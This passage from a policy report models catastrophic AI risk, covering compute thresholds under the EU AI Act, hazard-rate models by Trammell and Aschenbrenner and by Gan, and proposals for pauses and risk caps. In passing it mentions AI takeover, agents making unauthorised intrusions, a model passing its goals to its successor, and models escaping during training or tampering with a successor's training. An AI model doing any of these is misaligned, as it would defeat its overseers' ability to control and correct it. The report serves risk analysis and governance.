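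Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP. It must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk for other reasons, using criteria listed in the Act's Annex XIII, and some of these do concern use:

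| Criterion in the AI Act | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Training compute, or its estimated cost, time or energy use | Capability, indirectly |
| Number of parameters | Capability, indirectly |
| Quality and size of the training data | Capability, indirectly |
| Types of input and output, such as text or images | Capability |
| Results of capability tests | Capability |
| Impact on the EU market, presumed high with at least 10,000 registered business users | Reach |
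| Number of registered end users | Reach |

The Act therefore takes reach into account, but treats it differently from compute. Crossing 10^25 FLOP by itself creates a presumption of systemic risk, whereas having 10,000 business users creates only a presumption of high market impact, which the Commission then weighs with the other criteria. The EU's Digital Services Act uses reach more directly, requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, regardless of the technology they use.

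The Act also counts all compute used to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took about one percent as much compute. That advice looks worse now that developers put much more effort into the later stages of training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

Even the criteria for reach measure the number of trials poorly. A registered business counts once whether it sends a model ten requests a month or runs a million agents on it day and night. Internal use may not be counted at all. The 1,200 agents that communicated during OpenAI's cybersecurity test in July 2026 were mostly copies of an unreleased research model, so they would have added nothing to a count of registered users. If the danger comes from the number of tasks, regulators would need to know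 how many tasks a model performs and what it has permission to do.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies have their own safety frameworks, which set out what they will do when a model reaches certain thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reviewed early versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three covered whether a model could help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously. Some also covered persuasion and, to a lesser extent, deception.

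These are all capabilities, and they don't change with the volume of use. A model that can help a novice build a biological weapon has that ability whether it has one user or a billion. Training compute could still help determine when to test for it. Heim and Koessler cite the three companies' policies, in which "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for gains in efficiency) can help determine when to run evaluations during development.

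*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that OpenAI called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", which can mislead because risk also depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Measuring risk directly would take into account the number of users and tasks, which capability thresholds leave out, but there is so little data on catastrophic AI failures that any estimate would rely heavily on expert judgement. Heim and Koessler think such estimates should inform decisions about safeguards but are not yet reliable enough to determine them.

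Raman and colleagues criticise the frameworks for concentrating on the misuse of advanced capabilities. They expect the most likely harms, such as mass discrimination and job losses, to build up gradually as AI systems spread through important parts of society. Those harms are not catastrophes in the sense used in this report, but the chance of a rare catastrophic failure could also grow with use. A company that runs a model on a billion tasks takes a far greater risk of this kind than one that runs it on a million, but a threshold based only on capability would require the same safeguards from both.

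## What each view implies for slowing, pausing and capping risk

A government worried about AI catastrophe can slow development, pause it, or limit the risk that developers take. Slowing development keeps each generation of models in use for longer, which adds risk if the danger comes from running the current generation but not if it comes from moving to the next one. Economists have worked out when the delay is worth the added risk, but they measure exposure in months or levels of technology and leave out the number of copies being run.

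### Hurrying through dangerous levels

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, studied technology in general, not just AI. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, and they write it δ(A). Cumulative hazard is this rate added up over time:

H = ∫ δ(A) dt

Technology passes through each level once, so we can also add up the hazard level by level. The time that a small rise dA takes is dA divided by the speed of progress, dA/dt, which gives

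H = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Speed appears only in the denominator. Doubling it at every level halves the time spent there and therefore halves H.

For example, suppose the world has to pass through a range of technology that carries a hazard of 1 percent a year, after which the hazard falls almost to zero. If the passage takes 50 years, H is 0.5 and the risk is 39 percent. If it takes 25 years, the risk is 22 percent. People in the faster world would leave the dangerous period sooner, though they might conclude that speed had made them less safe because the period also arrived sooner.

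If the hazard never falls towards zero, the cumulative hazard H grows without limit and catastrophe is certain, however fast or slowly technology advances. Stopping for good also makes catastrophe certain, because even a small hazard adds up without limit if it lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

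This argument relies on an unlimited future. At a hazard of one in 10,000 a year, a world that stopped would have a 9.5 percent risk over a thousand years, which many people would prefer to a 22 percent risk over 25 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when permanent survival is impossible.

They expect the hazard to fall eventually because people will give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. Extra consumption will matter less to them, and their lives will be worth more. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the hazard rises at first and then declines fast enough for H to stay finite. In their simulation, the hazard is now 0.1 percent a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. Even a large acceleration, jumping ten years ahead, raises the chance of long-term survival only from about 65 to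 65.7 percent.

### Risk from new experiments

Developing a technology may be more dangerous than having it. To cover this case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the hazard rate

δ̄ × A^α × (dA/dt)^ζ

where δ̄ sets the overall scale, α determines whether advanced technologies are more dangerous to develop than simple ones, and ζ (zeta) determines how strongly the hazard responds to speed. Dividing by the speed, as before, gives

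H = ∫ δ̄ × A^α × (dA/dt)^(ζ − 1) dA

Doubling the speed therefore multiplies H by 2^(ζ − 1). The table shows the effect on a climb with a 39 percent risk at its original speed.

| ζ | Half speed | Original speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 39% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 39% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 39% | 51% |
| 2 | 22% | 39% | 63% |

Faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

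The economist Charles Jones compared developing risky technologies to Russian roulette. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that his model is essentially the case where ζ is 1 and α is −1, and Jones's later model of AI risk works the same way. In both models, the hazard rate is proportional to the growth rate of technology, so ten doublings of technology carry the same risk whether they take 35 years or 350. The hazard is purely capability-indexed, so people can reduce the risk only by making each doubling safer or by stopping early.

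A value of 1 implies that the risk from each experiment does not depend on how many others are under way. The value would be higher if rapid progress left developers too little time to learn from one model before they trained the next. It would be lower if simultaneous experiments shared the same risks. Safety measures can also strengthen the case for speed, because some of them protect against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is testing sewage for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories are working with pathogens, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

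Nobody has measured ζ for AI. In the model, only experiments that advance technology add hazard, so repeating an old training run would add none, however many companies did it.

Slowing down and stopping can have opposite effects on risk. If all the risk comes from new experiments, stopping is always safest, because the world never attempts the later ones. But if ζ is between 0 and 1 and the world will attempt all the experiments anyway, it is safer to do them quickly.

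The real hazard is probably a mixture. In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Suppose that existing technology carries a hazard of 1 percent a year, and that new experiments add 4 percent a year times the square of the speed (so ζ is 2). At a speed of v levels a year, the cumulative hazard for one level is

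0.01/v + 0.04v

This comes to 0.05 if the level takes one year, 0.04 if it takes two and 0.05 if it takes four. The safest pace is therefore two years per level. It would be four years if existing technology were only a quarter as dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that permanent stagnation can lower the risk from new experiments. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business publication, quotes the passage where they say this, but it overstates their case by citing the revised paper as proof that pausing only lengthens exposure to danger. A temporary pause can also be worthwhile if people use the time well. In the example above, a one-year pause adds 0.01 to H. If people learn enough in that year to make the next level more than a quarter safer, they will have more than offset that increase before they reach the level after.

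### Speeding up everything or only AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner attach three caveats to their argument. First, it is not an argument against regulating the use of dangerous technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from strict regulation arriving sooner. Second, when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than using it, the effect of speed is ambiguous. Third, they assume that governments balance safety against consumption optimally, and a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

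An assumption they discuss earlier in the paper matters even more for AI. The argument concerns an acceleration of all technology together, including whatever makes people safer. They show what can go wrong if safety measures improve with the calendar while dangerous technology speeds up. Suppose the hazard t years from now is

0.1 × (1 + t)^k / (1 + t)²

The numerator represents dangerous technology and the denominator represents safety. If k is 0.5, H never exceeds 0.2 and the total risk is 18 percent. If faster development raises k to 1.5, H grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain.

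A race between AI companies may be closer to this second example. More chips and better algorithms speed up AI, but they may not speed up legislation or international negotiations by the same amount. Slowing AI alone would then give these other processes time to catch up. An argument against slowing all technology therefore has little bearing on a pause in AI. Those who want a pause still need to show that safety improves during it.

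Use can also grow when technology has stopped advancing. If more people acquired dangerous tools each year, as in Sotos's model, permanent stagnation would be worse than Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model suggests, because the hazard would rise instead of staying constant.

### What slowing down buys

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies similar reasoning to the period when AI systems begin to do most AI research. The hazard rate is

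[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the frontier, from 0 for a system that fully automates software engineering to 1 for a system that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. As in the similar models at the start of the report, h(F) is the state hazard per month and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) added to S halves both hazards.

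In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, ζ is 0 for state hazard and 1 for step hazard. Therefore, without learning, slowing every part of the rise in capability never reduces the total risk. In Gan's model, slowing down helps mainly because safety researchers use the extra months to increase S.

The main numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo. As an example, the group supposes that the climb in AI capabilities takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which good regulation could reduce to about 40 percent. These numbers are judgments, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates from data.

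Gan also assumes, among other things, an even split between state and step hazard. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range, and at full speed the frontier crosses that half in about the last three months. The risk of catastrophe is therefore about 29 percent in the first 15 months and, if none occurs by then, about 65 percent in the last three.

This makes the timing of a pause very important. At the beginning, waiting for a month adds a state hazard of only 0.00235. Just before the end, it adds 0.60, or a 45 percent risk. Gan calculates the hazard saved by each month of a short pause as

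m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead (not the level of technology, as above) and w is the hazard per month of standing still. With safety research at its usual level, m is 0.086. At the start, A is 1.386, so a month of pause saves 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. The saving shrinks as the frontier advances, and after month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good. By then the current model is very dangerous and not much hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

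The value of m is almost entirely a guess. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, matching the AI Futures Project's figure for good regulation. That cut is therefore an input to the model, not a finding. The next table shows how much the results depend on m. Each rule delays development by up to a year, and each entry is the change from the 75 percent risk, in percentage points.

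| Rule | Safety research works as assumed | Safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Less compute for capability research, more for safety | −58.6 | +5.4 |
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety research | −54.8 | −4.9 |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Only older models allowed in AI research | −6.8 | +16.8 |

If safety research achieves nothing, the two rules that slow development without stopping it raise the risk, as the formula implies. Both pauses still lower it a little, because Gan assumes that the company's compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause. When development resumes, the company has more compute than it would otherwise have had at that stage, so it passes through the most dangerous levels faster. In this case, a year's pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard during the pause and removes 0.201 afterwards, which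 lowers the risk from 75 to about 70 percent.

This benefit depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If ζ were above 1 for the steps, using stockpiled chips to race through them after a pause could be more dangerous than never pausing. The AI Futures Project similarly warns that international agreements could leave large amounts of compute unused and lead to very rapid development when they end.

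### A pause with every chip serving customers

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways to slow development. A government could temporarily ban improvements to frontier models. It could require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to outside customers (such as 70 percent) and to published safety research (such as 25 percent). It could allow only models that finished training at least nine months ago to do AI research. Or it could cap the risk that each company creates, as judged by outside assessors.

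The ban is the simplest of these, and the group sees it as a stopgap. To enforce it, a government could require companies to use all their compute to run existing models for customers, which would leave none for training but let them keep earning money. If the danger depends only on how capable the most advanced systems are, this rule is nearly ideal. If it depends on the number of tasks, the rule prevents the risk from new training but adds risk by having existing models do more tasks.

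Gan models this pause, but h(F) does not depend on the number of copies, so serving customers appears in the model only as a benefit that safety measures may reduce.

This report extends Gan's analysis to compare two assumptions about use, keeping Gan's starting hazard of 0.00235 a month and ignoring safety learning. If the hazard stays constant, a 12-month pause at the start adds 12 × 0.00235 = 0.028 to H, a risk of 2.8 percent.

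Now suppose that the hazard is proportional to the compute that serves customers. In Gan's scenario, customers normally get 45 percent of a company's compute, so the hazard more than doubles on the day the pause begins and their share rises to 100 percent. Total compute also doubles every six months. With t in months,

H = 0.00235 × (100/45) × ∫₀¹² 2^(t/6) dt = 0.00235 × 2.22 × 25.97 = 0.136

The risk over the year is 12.7 percent, about four and a half times as high. By the last month, the model is nearly nine times as hazardous as it was before the pause, even though its capability hasn't changed.

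Direct proportion is a strong assumption, so it is worth comparing it with others:

| How the hazard changes during the pause | Risk over 12 months |
|---|---|
| It stays the same, as in Gan's model without learning | 2.8% |
| It grows with the square root of customers' compute | 5.9% |
| It grows in proportion to the company's total compute | 5.9% |
| It grows in proportion to customers' compute | 12.7% |
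| It grows in proportion to tasks, and tasks per unit of compute double | 19% |

The square root roughly allows for copies that fail or succeed together, so a fourfold increase in use only doubles the hazard. The third row covers the case where the compute used for research was already running AI agents. A pause would then change whom the copies work for without suddenly increasing their number. The last row allows for better software. The AI Futures Project points out that engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently during such a pause, so the same chips could handle more tasks.

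The calculation may overstate the danger in another way. An agent working inside an AI company may be able to tamper with its successor's training or get into the company's own computers, but most customers' agents have no such access. Moving compute from research to customers could therefore lower the hazard per task while raising the number of tasks.

Growth in use also changes what happens after the pause. When development resumes, the company has four times the compute it would otherwise have had at that level. Gan assumes this doubles its research speed. The company then spends half as long at each level but runs four times as many tasks per month, so it completes twice as many tasks at each level as it would have without a pause. This effect weakens as the company catches up with its original schedule, but it never disappears. If safety research achieves nothing and state hazard is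 proportional to customers' compute, the pause raises the total risk from 75 to about 84 percent. Gan's version of the same pause lowers the total to about 70 percent.

This suggests that a pause should limit use as well as training, not that pausing is a bad idea. If customers got no more compute than before the pause, the risk over the 12 months would return to 2.8 percent even on the count-indexed assumption. The company could give the remaining chips to safety researchers, as in the pause that does much better in Gan's table. It would lose some revenue, and governments would have to check that the work was safety research, which the AI Futures Project considers difficult. The Project would require companies to publish most of the work, so that anyone who used the compute to improve capabilities would share the results with competitors.

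But limiting all use equally would be wasteful. Agents with internet access and hacking tools have caused unauthorised intrusions at millions of times the rate in AI companies' ordinary internal work. A cap on the riskiest deployments could therefore remove most of the danger without affecting most customers.

### Per month, per hour or in total

Of the four proposals, only the cap on risk could directly address growth in both capability and use. The AI Futures Project argues that if a company finds its model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the company needs to withdraw that model, not just develop the next one more slowly. A risk cap would give the company a reason to withdraw it. But the cap has to be stated in some unit, and the total risk can grow while everyone stays within the limit.

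The group's example limits each company to a 1 percent risk per month. If three companies each create that much independent risk, the total reaches 40 percent in 17 months and 83 percent in five years. With ten companies, it reaches 82 percent in 17 months. Every company stays within the limit in all three cases. A company that split in two would be allowed twice the risk.

A monthly limit can also encourage delay that makes no one safer. Suppose the next step in capability carries a 10 percent risk however long it takes. A company could comply by spreading the step over about ten months, at 1 percent a month. The step would be just as dangerous, and the delay would add ten months of state hazard. In one severe case, where safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, Gan finds that a limit of about 1.6 percent per company per month raises the total risk from 75 to 95 percent,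 because it holds companies close to the limit for years.

Monthly limits may be impossible to meet in time. In Gan's scenario, the final model would have a state hazard 57 times the limit without any safety research, so researchers would have to halve the hazard nearly six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, and the work takes at least 17.2 months. That fits within the 30 months available (the original 18 plus a year of delay). But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the limit and the deadline.

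Gan also describes a plan that can meet both if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. The company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original schedule a year late. Since its compute has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only an eighth of it, and the rest can go to safety. At the lowest productivity that works, the total risk is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months, which Gan treats only as a drawback. On a count-indexed view, the wait would also reduce risk, because no customer's agent could start a catastrophe during that time.

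The AI Futures Project compares its proposed figure of 1 percent a month with the US aviation regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion per flight-hour, and calls its own figure enormously high by that standard. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, or nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit. But a company running many copies of a system is more like an airline than a single aircraft. If it runs 100,000 copies around the clock, they accumulate 73 million hours of operation a month, so 1 percent a month is one in 7.3 billion per copy-hour, which is about seven times stricter than the aviation limit.

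An AI company that met the aviation standard for each copy would therefore create a risk of about 7 percent a month. If it ran a million copies, the risk would be 52 percent a month, even though each copy's risk per hour stayed the same. Aviation regulators can tolerate a total risk that grows with traffic because a crash destroys one aircraft and they can ground the others while they find the cause, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to shut down the other copies and investigate.

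An hourly limit also works badly when copies share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model will cause a catastrophe soon after release, and otherwise it never will. Averaged over a year of operation by 100,000 copies, that risk is about one in 17.5 billion per copy-hour, well within the aviation limit. Running more copies would lower the figure without making the model any safer. The figure would also leave out hazards that arise before release, such as a model escaping during training or someone stealing its weights.

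In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues define thresholds in terms of harm, such as a limit on how much an AI system may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Because such chances are hard to estimate, they would mainly use risk thresholds to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, then judge individual models by those capabilities. This is sensible while use is steady, but the resulting capability threshold can become outdated as more people gain access, even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 percent risk per year and allows a capability because 10,000 people have access to it, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing the harm. If a million people later gain access, the risk rises to 63 percent a year, but a test of the model's capabilities would give the same result as before.

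Limiting the total risk avoids most of these problems. Gan notes that a monthly ceiling bounds the overall risk only loosely. In the scenario, companies that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would create a total risk of 77 percent. A budget for cumulative hazard would bound the total directly. To keep it to 5 percent over 30 months, three companies could each add a hazard of about 0.00057 per month, or one chance in 1,750. If a fourth company joined or the work took longer, each company's monthly allowance would have to shrink.

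Assessors would still have to estimate how much of the budget each company had used. They would need to know how much more capable the next model was likely to be and, for hazard from use, how many copies would run, what those copies could access and how likely they were to fail together. The AI Futures Project would give assessors the same access as a company's employees. It warns that companies would press them for favourable estimates, and that a hostile government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are easier to verify, but they don't show how many dangerous tasks the models are performing.
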